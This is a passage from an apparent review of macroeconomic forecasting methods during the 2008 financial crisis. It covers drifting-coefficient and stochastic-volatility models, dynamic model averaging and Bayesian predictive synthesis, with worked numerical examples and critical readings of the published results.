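$P_t$ is the variance of the coefficient given what the forecaster knows before seeing the outcome. The gain $k_t$ is large when the coefficient is uncertain and small when the data are noisy.

Suppose the model contains only mean growth, so $x_t$ is always 1. The estimate is 3 per cent, $P_t$ is 1 and $H$ is 4, which gives a gain of 0.2. If growth is then −3 per cent, the error is −6 and the estimate falls by 1.2 to 1.8. If mean growth has dropped to 1, the next forecast is 0.8 points too high instead of 2. But if the bad quarter was a single shock and the mean is still 3, the next forecast is 1.2 points too low.

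In *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging*, Koop and Korobilis (2011) set the speed of learning with a forgetting factor $\lambda$. Each quarter they divide the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients by $\lambda$, so old observations count less. In the model of mean growth, the gain settles at $1-\lambda$.

| Forgetting factor | Estimate after the miss of 6 points | Share of a lasting change learned in a year | Rise in MSFE when nothing changes |
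|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.94 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.70 | 19% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 1.80 | 59% | 11% |

Koop and Korobilis consider forgetting factors of 0.95 to 0.99 reasonable for quarterly data. Even at 0.95, the fastest setting in that range, a model's parameters would have adjusted to only a fifth of a lasting change within a year.

The gain also depends on the predictor. If $x_t$ is a credit spread measured from its usual level, both $x_t$ and the gain are close to zero in calm years, so the filter barely updates its estimate of how spreads affect growth. When a crisis begins, a drifting model can therefore have an estimate based on little recent evidence, just when that coefficient matters most.

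### Stochastic volatility

Drifting coefficients change what the model predicts. Stochastic volatility instead changes how large a miss the model allows for. In its usual form, the logarithm of the disturbance variance follows a random walk:

$$\log H_t = \log H_{t-1} + \nu_t$$

Modelling the logarithm of the variance keeps the variance positive. After several large errors, the estimated variance rises and the density forecasts widen. A model with constant volatility cannot adjust this way, so its densities, which reflected the volatile 1970s, were too wide during the Great Moderation.

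A model with both drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility can attribute a forecast error to a change in the coefficients or to a larger disturbance. In the earlier example, suppose the model also estimates that the standard deviation of the disturbances has tripled, so that $H$ is 36 instead of 4. The gain drops from 0.2 to 0.03, and the miss of 6 points lowers estimated mean growth only to 2.84. Stochastic volatility therefore reduces the effect of noisy quarters on the coefficient estimates, and it can improve point forecasts even when the coefficients are fixed. But it also slows learning if the mean really has changed.

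### A drifting VAR before the crisis

The best-known evidence for drifting parameters comes from D'Agostino, Gambetti and Giannone (2013), who forecast US inflation, unemployment and the three-month interest rate using a VAR with drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility. The working version, *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Structural Change* (2009), used real-time data and covered horizons of up to three years. The table shows MSFEs for 1970–2007 relative to a simple benchmark that forecasts no change in unemployment or the interest rate and sets inflation equal to its average over the last four quarters.

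| Forecast | Fixed VAR, all past data | Fixed VAR, last ten years | Drifting VAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 1 year ahead | 1.37 | 1.22 | 0.62 |
| Unemployment, 1 year ahead | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Interest rate, 1 year ahead | 0.96 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Inflation, 3 years ahead | 1.93 | 1.60 | 0.72 |
| Unemployment, 3 years ahead | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Interest rate, 3 years ahead | 1.03 | 1.32 | 0.84 |

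The drifting VAR was far more accurate for inflation, whose typical level rose in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s. For unemployment, the fixed VAR that used all past data was more accurate. A fixed VAR re-estimated on the last ten years was less accurate than the drifting VAR in every row.

The model did well with very little drift. D'Agostino and colleagues started by assuming that coefficients change slowly, and assuming even slower change gave about the same accuracy on average. They also discarded explosive coefficients, which make forecasts drift ever further from normal levels. Keeping these coefficients raised the average relative MSFE three years ahead from 0.72 to 0.95. This matters in a crisis because a few huge errors can push drifting coefficients into the explosive range.

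The evaluation ends in 2007, so it includes no quarter of the recession. It also can't separate the effects of the two features, because the drifting VAR had both and the fixed VARs had neither.

### Which feature earned the gains

Clark and Ravazzolo (2012; journal version 2015), in *The Macroeconomic Forecasting Performance of Autoregressive Models with Alternative Specifications*, come closer to separating the effects of drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility. They used real-time US data to forecast GDP growth, inflation, unemployment and the three-month interest rate from 1985 to mid-2011, one to eight quarters ahead. They compared a VAR with constant volatility, the same VAR with stochastic volatility, and a VAR with both stochastic volatility and drifting coefficients.

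Stochastic volatility accounted for most of the gains. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, it lowered the root mean squared error by 10 per cent and raised the average log score by 0.19. Adding drifting coefficients nearly eliminated the reduction in error and cut the gain in log score to 0.12. Clark and Ravazzolo found no consistent advantage from drifting coefficients across variables and horizons, and their UK results were similar.

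In models that predict each series from its own past, drifting parameters improved point forecasts of inflation and the interest rate. Stochastic volatility alone cut the root mean squared error of inflation forecasts two years ahead by 9 per cent, and adding drift brought the reduction to 17 per cent. For the interest rate, drift helped at shorter horizons, raising the reduction from 2 to 22 per cent one quarter ahead, but it made no difference two years ahead.

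The crisis changes this picture. Clark and Ravazzolo report average results up to the end of 2007 and up to mid-2011, and the difference between the two gives approximate results for the 14 quarters from 2008 onwards. The next table shows these results for forecasts a year ahead. Errors are ratios to those of the VAR with constant volatility, and log scores are average gains per quarter over that model.

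| Variable, 2008 to mid-2011 | Error: volatility only | Error: volatility and drift | Log score: volatility only | Log score: volatility and drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.87 | 1.00 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Inflation | 0.90 | 1.31 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Unemployment | 0.91 | 0.94 | −2.0 | +1.4 |
| Interest rate | 0.88 | 0.55 | −0.9 | +0.4 |

For point forecasts, drifting parameters helped only with the interest rate, which fell close to zero and stayed there. They made inflation forecasts much worse, even though the drifting VAR had been the best of the three models for year-ahead inflation before 2008. Inflation had swung from very high to negative within two quarters, and drifting parameters can easily adjust to such a swing as if it were a lasting change.

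The log scores are more favourable to drift, probably because Clark and Ravazzolo let the coefficients keep drifting over the forecast period, which widens the forecast distribution at longer horizons. In the calm years before 2008, the wider distribution lowered the scores, and the drifting VAR scored 0.1 to 0.2 below the constant-volatility VAR for all four variables. In the crisis, the wider distribution raised the scores for unemployment and the interest rate. These are averages over 14 quarters in which a few extreme outcomes weigh heavily, so the exact sizes mean little.

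The model with stochastic volatility alone did badly on year-ahead unemployment because its volatility estimates had fallen during the Great Moderation, which made its forecast densities too narrow. The constant-volatility VAR had wider densities because its estimates still reflected the volatile 1970s. For forecasts one quarter ahead, Clark and Ravazzolo found that the constant-volatility VAR scored better for a few quarters of the crisis. The stochastic-volatility model regained its lead once its estimated volatility had risen enough.

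The random walk makes the problem worse at longer horizons, because a model that starts from low volatility predicts that it will stay low on average. Clark and Ravazzolo also tried volatility that tends to return to a normal level. For unemployment two years ahead, this reduced the loss in average log score relative to constant volatility from 0.71 to 0.12 over the whole sample. It also reduced the gain for GDP growth in calm years, so a forecaster who uses it accepts slightly worse forecasts in those years in exchange for protection against a crisis.

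### Dynamic model averaging

A regression with drifting coefficients uses the same predictors throughout. Dynamic model averaging (DMA), which Raftery, Kárný and Ettler introduced in 2010 for an industrial application, also lets the predictors change. It runs many such regressions, each with a different set of predictors, and averages their forecasts with weights that depend less on older evidence.

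Each quarter the method takes three steps:

1. Raise every model's weight to the power $\alpha$, a number just below one, and rescale the weights to sum to one. This moves them slightly towards equality.
2. Average the models' forecasts with these weights.
3. When the outcome arrives, multiply each weight by the density that the model gave to it, rescale again, and update each model's coefficients with the Kalman filter.

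DMA therefore has two forgetting factors, $\lambda$ for the coefficients and $\alpha$ for the weights. They make it practical to work with a very large number of models. Koop and Korobilis used 14 possible predictors of US inflation, and including or excluding each one gives 16,384 models. Fully describing how the best model might switch from quarter to quarter would require a probability for every pair of models, or about 268 million probabilities. With forgetting factors, the computer only has to run one filter per model.

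Koop and Korobilis tested DMA on two measures of inflation, using real-time quarterly data from 1960 to the end of 2008. In most cases it forecast much better than the alternatives, on both squared errors and log scores. The useful predictors changed substantially over time. The published version, *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging* (2012), reports substantial improvements over simple regressions and over models in which only the coefficients drift, so letting the set of predictors change improved forecasts beyond what drifting coefficients alone achieved.

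This is good evidence that DMA is useful for forecasting inflation, but weak evidence about the crisis. The data stop in the quarter after Lehman Brothers failed, so the test covers the sudden fall in prices but none of the aftermath. The predictors include commodity prices, housing starts, share prices and the term spread, but no credit spread, which also limits what DMA could have detected.

The forecaster also has to choose the two forgetting factors. *Dynamic Model Averaging for Practitioners in Economics and Finance* (2016) describes a software package that runs every regression at several speeds of coefficient drift and averages over the speeds as well. Speeds that fit the data badly lose weight in the average. The user still has to set the other factor, $\alpha$.

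### Choosing how fast to forget

A single value of $\alpha$ is a compromise, because slow forgetting suits calm periods and fast forgetting suits sudden changes. Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection*, let the speed of forgetting vary. They first run DMA with a dozen different forgetting factors, from 1 (no forgetting) to almost 0. They then treat the resulting combinations as models and weight them by their recent scores, again with forgetting. After a sudden change, the fast-forgetting combinations score better and gain weight, which returns to the slow ones when conditions settle.

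The method was tested on a simulated variable whose level jumped repeatedly between −1, 0 and 1. Each of 20 forecasters assumed a different fixed level, so no forecaster was right all the time.

| Method | Average log score |
|---|---|
| BMA | −4.34 |
| Bayesian predictive synthesis | −0.73 |
| DeCo | −0.57 |
| Average of the best three or four recent forecasters | −0.52 |
| DMA | −0.50 |
| Loss discounting | −0.42 |

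BMA soon settled on one forecaster and could not recover after the level changed. Loss discounting gave the outcomes a density about 8 per cent higher on average than DMA did. It also has a practical advantage, since it did well with a wide range of settings, while DMA's score depended heavily on the chosen forgetting factor. Bernaciak and Griffin chose the settings for DMA and their own method using only the first 250 periods, but tuned Bayesian predictive synthesis, DeCo and the average of recent best forecasters with hindsight. If anything, the comparison therefore favours those three methods.

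The simulation was still close to ideal for a method that learns how quickly to discount the past, because it had 2,001 periods, equal to 500 years of quarterly data, and at least one forecaster was always near the right level. In 2008 forecasters had one large change to learn from, and most of their models failed to predict it.

On real data, loss discounting did best with monthly exchange rates. Bernaciak and Griffin combined up to 2,048 models using data from 1989 to 2020. In the smaller set of 32 models, loss discounting scored better than DMA, DeCo and a plain average, and it still performed well when exchange rates became more volatile. However, they present their US inflation results, which used only four models, as illustrating the method's limits.

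### Volatility that variables share

The models that Clark and Ravazzolo tested give each variable its own volatility, but in a crisis many variables become volatile together. Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, include this shared volatility in a constant-coefficient VAR of 20 quarterly US series. Three hidden factors, for real activity, prices and financial conditions, drive common movements, and each factor has its own changing volatility. Higher volatility in a series can also change its expected value, so greater uncertainty may lower forecast growth.

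Hiraki and colleagues compared the model with a VAR of the same 20 series in which each variable had its own stochastic volatility. The forecasts start in 2000, and the models are re-estimated each quarter on a growing sample. The table shows the percentage by which their fullest model reduced the MSFE relative to this benchmark. Negative numbers mean it forecast worse.

| Variable | Normal times, 1 quarter ahead | 2008–2009, 1 quarter ahead | 2020–2021, 1 quarter ahead | 2008–2009, 4 quarters ahead |
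|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 6 | −14 | −12 | −4 |
| Consumer price inflation | −8 | 6 | 30 | −24 |
| Unemployment | −12 | −5 | −14 | −19 |
| Housing starts | 6 | 34 | −29 | 27 |
| Federal funds rate | −36 | 52 | 46 | −97 |
| Five-year bond rate minus federal funds rate | 17 | 75 | 64 | 62 |

Hiraki and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that their model adapts better to a crisis. The model forecast interest rates one quarter ahead much better than the benchmark, but the benchmark forecast GDP growth and unemployment better in both crises. Across all 20 series, the model improved one-quarter-ahead forecasts for 14 in normal times, 14 in 2008–2009 and 9 in 2020–2021. In the financial crisis, it improved year-ahead forecasts for only 8. The error for the federal funds rate almost doubled at that horizon, and Hiraki and colleagues suggest that the zero lower bound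 on interest rates reduced the gains at longer horizons.

Different versions of the model also did better in the two crises. In the version in the table, a movement in a factor tends to persist into the next quarter. When Hiraki and colleagues removed this persistence, the MSFE for GDP growth was more than twice the benchmark's in 2008–2009 but 6 per cent lower than the benchmark's in 2020–2021. This fits the shape of the two recessions. Output kept falling for several quarters in the financial crisis, but in 2020 it collapsed and rebounded almost at once, so forecasts of a continued fall were badly wrong. A forecaster who chose the version that did better in 2008–2009 would have had the worse one for GDP in 2020.

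For density forecasts, Hiraki and colleagues focus on eight series for prices, wages, interest rates and spreads. In early 2008 most versions of their model had lower log scores than the benchmark, but for most of the series they overtook it within a few quarters. Whether the factors persisted made little difference to density forecasts a year ahead. During the pandemic, persistent factors gave better density forecasts for prices at both horizons, while factors without persistence did better for interest rates and spreads.

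### Does it help to learn after the miss?

All these models adjust too late to predict a sudden collapse. The Kalman filter changes a coefficient only after a forecast error, and estimated volatility rises only after outcomes have become more extreme, so neither could have given advance warning of the collapse in late 2008. But a model that has adjusted to its errors in a recession may forecast better in the years that follow.

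In the model of mean growth, this defence works against a lasting change but not against a single shock. Suppose mean growth falls permanently by 2 points and the disturbances have a standard deviation of 2. Over the next three years, the fall adds 48 to the total squared error of a model that keeps the old mean, but only about 16 to that of a drifting model with a gain of 0.2, including the extra noise in its estimate. The reduction of 32 offsets the error that this noise adds over 71 calm quarters, or about 18 years. If growth instead differs from the forecast by 6 points because of a single shock, the drifting model saves nothing, and its unnecessary correction adds 4 to its total squared error afterwards.

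The results for 2008 to mid-2011 fit this distinction. Letting parameters drift made forecasts much more accurate for the interest rate, which had moved to a new level for years. For year-ahead GDP growth, the drifting VAR was no more accurate than the VAR with constant coefficients and constant volatility, and clearly less accurate than the one with stochastic volatility alone. But Clark and Ravazzolo's sample includes only the first two years of the recovery. Over the longer recovery to 2013, Aastveit, Carriero and colleagues found that dropping old data sharply reduced GDP forecast errors in a small VAR, so some adaptation did help.

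The case for letting volatility change is stronger because forecasters need less data to detect the change. A few large errors are enough to show that density forecasts are too narrow, but it takes many quarters to distinguish a lower mean from a run of negative shocks. A forecaster in early 2009 could therefore have widened the density forecasts with some confidence, but would still have had to guess how much of the fall in growth would last.

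## What did Bayesian predictive synthesis achieve in the crisis?

Bayesian predictive synthesis (BPS) combines forecasts by using them as inputs to a regression for the outcome. Like a model with drifting parameters, the combination adjusts to its own errors. The regression has an intercept and unrestricted coefficients, so the combined forecast can lie outside the range of the individual forecasts. An ordinary average always stays within that range, which was a serious weakness in late 2008.

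### Forecasts as data

In BPS, a decision maker, such as a central banker, receives a density forecast from each of several models or people. In *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, McAlinn and West (2017; final version 2019) treat these forecasts as data about the outcome.

Suppose first that each forecaster $j$ supplies an exact number $x_j$. The decision maker need not take the numbers at face value, because one forecaster may usually be too optimistic and two others may rely on the same information. A distribution $\alpha(y \mid x)$, the synthesis function, describes what the decision maker would believe about the outcome $y$ after seeing all the numbers. In practice each forecaster supplies a density $h_j$ instead. BPS therefore treats $x_j$ as a hidden input whose possible values the density describes, and averages over these values:

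$$p(y \mid h_1, \dots, h_J) = \int \alpha(y \mid x)\, h_1(x_1) \cdots h_J(x_J)\, dx$$

A computer can do this by drawing one number from each density, using the synthesis function to draw an outcome, and repeating both steps many times.

The theory leaves the choice of synthesis function open. If the function picks one of the inputs at random with fixed probabilities, the result is a linear pool, and BMA is the case in which those are the models' probabilities of being true. McAlinn and West chose a regression with drifting coefficients:

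$$y_t = \theta_{0,t} + \theta_{1,t}x_{1,t} + \dots + \theta_{J,t}x_{J,t} + \nu_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \omega_t$$

DeCo also uses drifting weights to combine draws from the forecasts, but it has no intercept and its weights are positive and sum to one, whereas a BPS coefficient can be negative or larger than one. One forgetting factor sets how fast the BPS coefficients drift, and another sets how fast the variance of the disturbance $\nu_t$ changes.

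Each quarter, the computer estimates the hidden inputs and the coefficients by alternating between two steps thousands of times. It draws a path for the coefficients given the current inputs, then redraws the inputs to fit the past outcomes given those coefficients.

### Why the weights need not sum to one

If each density is normal with mean $h_j$ and variance $H_j$, and the coefficients are known, the combined forecast has

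$$\text{mean} = \theta_0 + \sum_j \theta_j h_j, \qquad \text{variance} = v + \sum_j \theta_j^2 H_j$$

where $v$ is the variance of the disturbance. Recall the two forecasters who each know one of the two drivers of growth. The average of their forecasts has an MSFE of 0.66, because it includes only half of each driver's effect. If both supply point forecasts, a regression gives each a coefficient of 1 and lowers the MSFE to 0.16, which is as good as a single model with both drivers. No weights that sum to one could do this.

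The gain is smaller with density forecasts, because a larger coefficient also widens the combined density. If each forecaster states the correct variance of 1.16, the coefficients with the best expected log score are about 0.63 each, and the MSFE is 0.44, still a third lower than the average's.

### What an intercept can correct

Suppose one model forecasts growth of 2 per cent and another forecasts 3, and the outcome is −3. Every average with positive weights lies between 2 and 3, so it misses by at least 5 points. BPS does no better in that quarter if it starts with an intercept of zero and coefficients of one half, because it then forecasts 2.5.

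The difference comes afterwards. For simplicity, suppose only the intercept adjusts, by a fifth of each error. The miss of 5.5 points lowers it to −1.1. The table shows three possibilities for the next quarter, with errors calculated as forecast minus outcome.

| Next quarter | Plain average | Outcome | Error of the average | Error with the intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models unchanged, growth still −3 | 2.5 | −3 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
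| Models unchanged, growth back to 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | −1.1 |
| Models now forecast −3 on average, growth still −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −1.1 |

Like Liu and Vasnev's correction of the average, the intercept helps only if the shared bias persists. After four quarters like the one in the first row, counting that one, the combined forecast would have fallen to −0.7. But the professional forecasters had largely corrected their forecasts by February 2009, so an intercept that had moved after the errors of late 2008 would have lowered a first-quarter forecast that was already close to the outcome.

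In the full method the coefficients also adjust, which makes the intercept hard to interpret. If every model forecasts 2 and the sum of the coefficients falls from 1 to 0.6, the intercept must rise by 0.8 to keep the combined forecast the same. A rising intercept can therefore mean that the method is relying less on the models, even if their forecasts are not too low.

### US inflation from 1990 to 2014

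McAlinn and West tested BPS on US inflation, measured as the annual change in the GDP price index. They combined four simple models whose coefficients and volatility drift over time. Two predict inflation from its own past, one using one quarter and one using three. The other two use the same lags but add the short-term interest rate and unemployment. The data begin in 1961. McAlinn and West began training the combination methods in 1977 and tested them on the 100 quarters from 1990 to 2014.

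The table shows MSFEs and total log scores. The log scores are relative to ordinary BPS for forecasts one quarter ahead, and to a version of BPS tuned to the longer horizon for forecasts four quarters ahead.

| Forecast | MSFE, 1 quarter | MSFE, 4 quarters | Log score, 1 quarter | Log score, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lags of all variables | 0.0598 | 0.4156 | −8.6 | −97.8 |
| BMA | 0.0617 | 0.4882 | −9.0 | −100.3 |
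| Equal-weights linear pool | 0.0575 | 0.4275 | −8.8 | −80.5 |
| DeCo | 0.0571 | 0.4156 | – | – |
| BPS | 0.0512 | 0.4001 | 0 | −166.0 |
| BPS tuned to 4 quarters | – | 0.3686 | – | 0 |

One quarter ahead, the MSFE of BPS was 10 per cent lower than DeCo's, 11 per cent lower than the linear pool's and 17 per cent lower than BMA's. The gain was small in practical terms because three of the four quarters in each annual change are already known. The root mean squared error was 0.23 percentage points for BPS and 0.24 for the pool. On average, BPS gave the actual outcomes a density about 9 per cent higher than the pool did.

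The methods differed in how much they could still adapt. By 1990, BMA had moved almost all its weight to the model with three lags of inflation alone. DeCo also favoured that model, and its weights hardly changed afterwards. BPS relied more on the model with three lags of all the variables, and it sharply cut the coefficient on the inflation-only model during the financial crisis, when that model's forecasts deteriorated. The intercept played a smaller role in the short-term forecasts than in those four quarters ahead, so most of the short-term gain probably came from BPS changing how much it relied on each model.

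### Tuning the combination to its horizon

The ordinary version of BPS learns from its one-quarter-ahead forecast errors. To forecast a year ahead, it projects its coefficients forward and applies them to the models' year-ahead densities. Its point forecasts remained competitive, but its density forecasts were worse, with a total log score 60 to 86 points below those of all the rivals with reported scores.

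The variance formula shows how this can happen. Suppose four models each forecast inflation a year ahead with a variance of 0.4, and each has a coefficient of one quarter. BPS draws their inputs independently, so together they contribute a variance of only 0.1. A disturbance variance learned from one-quarter errors might add 0.05. The combined variance is 0.15, while the actual MSFE was 0.40. The models tend to miss in the same direction, and a disturbance variance learned from small short-term errors does not account for this.

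The tuned version instead relates each outcome to the models' forecasts from four quarters earlier, so its intercept, coefficients and disturbance variance reflect year-ahead errors. In the study's strongest result, it had an MSFE of 0.3686, 14 per cent below the linear pool's, and gave the outcomes more than twice the pool's density on average.

Besides the tuning, McAlinn and West used a forgetting factor of 0.99 for the coefficients instead of 0.95, and allowed much less initial uncertainty about them. They expected the simple models to contain little information about inflation a year ahead, so they preferred smoother coefficients. The comparison does not separate the effects of these changes.

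A tuned combination also updates late. Year-ahead forecasts made in the fourth quarter of 2008 could not affect the coefficients until after the fourth quarter of 2009, and with a forgetting factor of 0.99, the coefficients then adjust only slowly. The gain in year-ahead densities therefore probably came more from a realistic variance than from a quick response to the crisis.

### Six series and five models

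A central bank weighs inflation against unemployment, so it needs forecasts that are consistent with each other. McAlinn, Aastveit and colleagues (2018; final version 2020) extended BPS to several series at once in *Multivariate Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Macroeconomic Forecasting*. They forecast six monthly US series: core consumer prices, wages, unemployment, consumption, an index of new manufacturing orders as a measure of investment, and the federal funds rate.

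Their five models are VARs with drifting coefficients that differ only in which past months they use. Each series has its own regression, with an intercept and one coefficient for each model, so a model can matter for wages but hardly matter for inflation. BMA, by contrast, gives each VAR a single weight for all the series. The disturbances of the six regressions can be correlated.

The table shows the percentage by which BPS reduced the MSFE relative to the best of the five VARs for each series over 2001–2015. Negative numbers mean that BPS was less accurate. BPS was tuned separately to each horizon.

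| Series | 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead | 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core inflation | 4 | 49 | 66 |
| Wages | 4 | −24 | −8 |
| Unemployment | −1 | 8 | 23 |
| Consumption | 3 | 19 | 41 |
| Investment | 3 | 33 | 84 |
| Federal funds rate | 1 | 29 | 75 |

One month ahead, BPS roughly matched or slightly beat the best VAR for every series. This is useful because the best VAR differed between series, and a forecaster could not have known which to pick. BPS also beat BMA for all six series. Its joint density forecasts scored 31 log points higher than those of the best VAR over 180 months, or about 0.17 a month.

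The large gains at longer horizons partly reflect how poorly the competing models forecast. For the federal funds rate two years ahead, the best VAR had an MSFE of 21.8, a typical error of 4.7 percentage points, while BPS had an MSFE of 5.5. Always predicting 3 per cent would have given an MSFE below 9, because the rate stayed between 0 and 6 per cent throughout the test. An intercept makes it easy to improve on forecasts as poor as the VAR's, because the combination can largely ignore the models and predict something close to a constant. McAlinn and colleagues found that the models contained little signal at long horizons and that the intercept adapted more.

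The study did not compare BPS with an equal-weights pool, DeCo or a forecast of no change. At 12 and 24 months, BMA had put all its weight on the VAR that uses only the previous month. The study therefore shows that BPS can improve on a set of weak models, but not that it improves on them more than a plain average does.

For inflation one month ahead, BPS was about as accurate as the best VARs until the crisis and more accurate during and after it. Its largest coefficients for inflation were on VARs with short lags before the crisis and on VARs that reach back nine or twelve months afterwards. For unemployment, the VAR with only one lag gained influence, which makes sense if older trends had become irrelevant after such a sudden rise in unemployment.

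These coefficients are hard to interpret when two models make nearly the same forecast, because coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 then give nearly the same result as 1.5 and −0.5, and the data can barely distinguish the two pairs. McAlinn and colleagues found that the one-month coefficients were most erratic in the calm years before the crisis, when the models agreed closely. They also attribute the erratic movement to their starting assumption that the intercepts were close to zero, which forced the coefficients to absorb more of the adjustment.

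### How dependence between forecasts changed

BPS also measures how the forecasts relate to each other. The models' hidden inputs are independent under the submitted densities. Once the outcome is known, the inputs that could have produced it are no longer independent, and their correlations can be calculated.

In an example with two inputs, the means are 2 and 3, both variances are 1, both coefficients are one half, and the disturbance variance is 0.5. If the outcome is −3, BPS revises the inputs down to −0.75 and 0.25 and attributes the rest of the miss to the disturbance. The revised inputs have a correlation of −0.33 because the outcome roughly determines their sum, so if one was higher, the other was probably lower.

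With five models and six series, there are 30 hidden inputs each month. McAlinn and colleagues compare their correlations at three dates:

- In December 2003, the correlations between series within each model were strong, some positive and some negative. Those between models were weaker. The VARs with one lag and with twelve lags, for example, were negatively related for every series except the interest rate.
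- In December 2008, negative correlations between models had become much stronger. The VARs with one, three and twelve lags formed clear blocks. The VAR that reaches back nine months was strongly related to the one with three lags but hardly to the others.
- In December 2014, according to the text (a caption gives December 2013), almost all dependence between models had disappeared, and only mild links within models remained.

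McAlinn and colleagues read these changes as evidence that the structure of the economy shifted, and stress that the calm period after the crisis differed from the one before it. This agrees with the finding by Aastveit, Carriero and colleagues that unemployment and output stopped moving together in the usual way.

Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that each model's forecasts became more uncertain. In the example above, if both models' variances rise from 1 to 4 and nothing else changes, the correlation goes from −0.33 to −0.67. The five VARs have drifting volatility, so their densities would have widened in late 2008. It is therefore hard to tell how much new economic relationships contributed to the stronger negative correlations.

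The inflation study measured dependence between models by the share of variation in one model's hidden input that the other models' inputs explain. This share was high but fell over the test period, and was lower for forecasts four quarters ahead than for those one quarter ahead. During the crisis, the one-quarter-ahead forecasts from the model with three lags of all variables improved while those from the inflation-only model got worse, and the dependence between the two models weakened. Four quarters ahead, both models forecast badly, and their errors became more alike.

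### The apparent signal in early 2008

McAlinn and colleagues also measured how far the revised inputs lay from the submitted densities each month, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. This divergence rose sharply during the dot-com bust, in early 2008, and after the financial crisis. They suggest that the rise in early 2008 reflected early signs of the recession.

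But McAlinn and colleagues acknowledge that they calculated these estimates with data up to the end of 2015, so the estimates for early 2008 reflect what happened in the following seven years. They do not report the different estimates that a forecaster would have had at the time.

Even a real-time version would mainly measure surprise after the event, because the divergence rises when the outcome turns out to be far from the forecast. In the example with two inputs, the divergence is 0.1 if the outcome is 2.5, exactly as forecast, and 7.7 if it is −3. A series of moderate surprises in early 2008 could still have alerted a forecaster before the collapse that autumn, but checking this would require a test that uses only the data available at the time.

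### How robust was BPS in the crisis?

Both papers describe BPS as robust in economic distress. For the inflation study, the evidence is a set of charts in which the running MSFE of BPS stays fairly level in the crisis while those of competing methods rise. McAlinn and West mark four periods of stress, including the second quarter of 2009 to the first quarter of 2010. The results table covers all 100 quarters together and gives no separate score for 2007–2009.

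A few quarters could also account for BPS's lead. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the squared errors add up to 5.75 for the linear pool and 5.12 for BPS. A single quarter could produce that difference of 0.63 if the pool missed by about 0.8 points and BPS did not miss at all. The published totals don't show whether the lead came mostly from the crisis or built up steadily. If it came mostly from the crisis, it would be evidence that BPS did well then, but only weak evidence about the next crisis. If it built up steadily, we could learn little about crises from it.

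The inflation study also used revised data, as published in early 2015, so it does not show how BPS would have performed at the time. Since all the rivals used the same data, it is unclear whether this biased the comparison for or against BPS.

How the researchers chose the settings is a further concern. Both papers report that they tried a range of starting assumptions and forgetting factors, and chose values that gave good forecasts from the individual models and from BPS. Neither paper says whether they made this choice using only data from before the test period. A forecaster in 1990 or 2001 could not have known which values would later work well.

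McAlinn and West report that nearby settings lead to the same conclusions, as do McAlinn and colleagues for their six series. This makes it less likely that the results depend on one lucky value. But they do not report scores for the other settings, and settings close to a good choice will usually do well too. McAlinn and West recommend that users experiment on an initial training period, lowering the forgetting factor if the coefficients look too static and raising it if they look too jumpy.

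They also tested BPS on simulated data in which the process switched at random between the same four kinds of model. One quarter ahead, BPS had an MSFE nearly 20 per cent better than the best model and the best conventional combination. Four quarters ahead, the tuned version did best, especially when switches were rare, while the untuned version did worse than BMA. These results support the claim that BPS adapts when the best model changes. But one of the four models was always correct, so the simulations do not show how BPS performs when every model fails, as in 2008.

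BPS did less well in tests by other researchers. It scored worse than DeCo and dynamic model averaging in Bernaciak and Griffin's simulation, and its interval for the pound hardly reacted to the crisis in Wu and Griffin's test. Neither McAlinn study forecast GDP, the variable that forecasters got most wrong.

### Surveys whose members come and go

Standard BPS needs a forecast from every forecaster in every period, so it cannot be used with most surveys. If three forecasters predict 1, 2 and 6 per cent, the average is 3 per cent. If the third skips the next round, the average falls to 1.5 per cent even though the other two have not changed their forecasts. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) adapted BPS to avoid such jumps in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*.

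Bayesian predictive synthesis can handle absent forecasters by keeping a hidden input for every forecaster and inferring the missing inputs from the rest. Suppose two forecasters each have a coefficient of 0.5, and their inputs have equal variances and a correlation of 0.99. When one leaves, 99 per cent of its coefficient passes to the other, whose coefficient rises to 0.995. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the remaining coefficient stays at 0.5 and the absent forecaster's usual prediction goes into the intercept. The combined density also becomes wider because the missing forecast is uncertain.

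Johnson and colleagues applied the method to year-ahead inflation forecasts from 16 members of the ECB survey. In their main results, the root mean squared error was 7 or 8 per cent lower than with equal weights. The total log score was 32 to 33 points higher over 57 quarters, which means the forecast density at the actual inflation rate was about 75 per cent higher on average.

The test period starts in the third quarter of 2010, so the financial crisis serves only as training data, with missing forecasts interpolated. The gains from BPS came mainly during the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed. During the surge, BPS shifted weight sharply from the individual forecasters to the intercept, as it should when they all miss in the same direction for several quarters. In the middle of the sample, it had fallen behind equal weights on log scores. This suggests that BPS helps most when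 forecasters share a lasting error, and that it can be somewhat less accurate than equal weights in calmer periods.

The gain in point forecasts depends on the assumed correlation between forecasters. It was similar at correlations of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, but when Johnson and colleagues set the correlation to zero, the error was 13 to 16 per cent higher than with equal weights. With 20 forecasters instead of 16 and a correlation of 0.99, the gain shrank to between 2 and 4 per cent. The log score stayed at least 26 points above that of equal weights in every version they report, so the case for better density forecasts is stronger than the case for better point forecasts.

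### Coefficients that can jump or switch off

In standard BPS, every coefficient drifts continually. This suits gradual change, but a coefficient may need to jump after a structural break, and in a calm period the drift adds noise. Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song (2025), in *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle*, let each coefficient stay constant, drift, jump, or switch to zero for a while. In simulations with 300 periods, their method identified almost exactly the periods in which a predictor was irrelevant.

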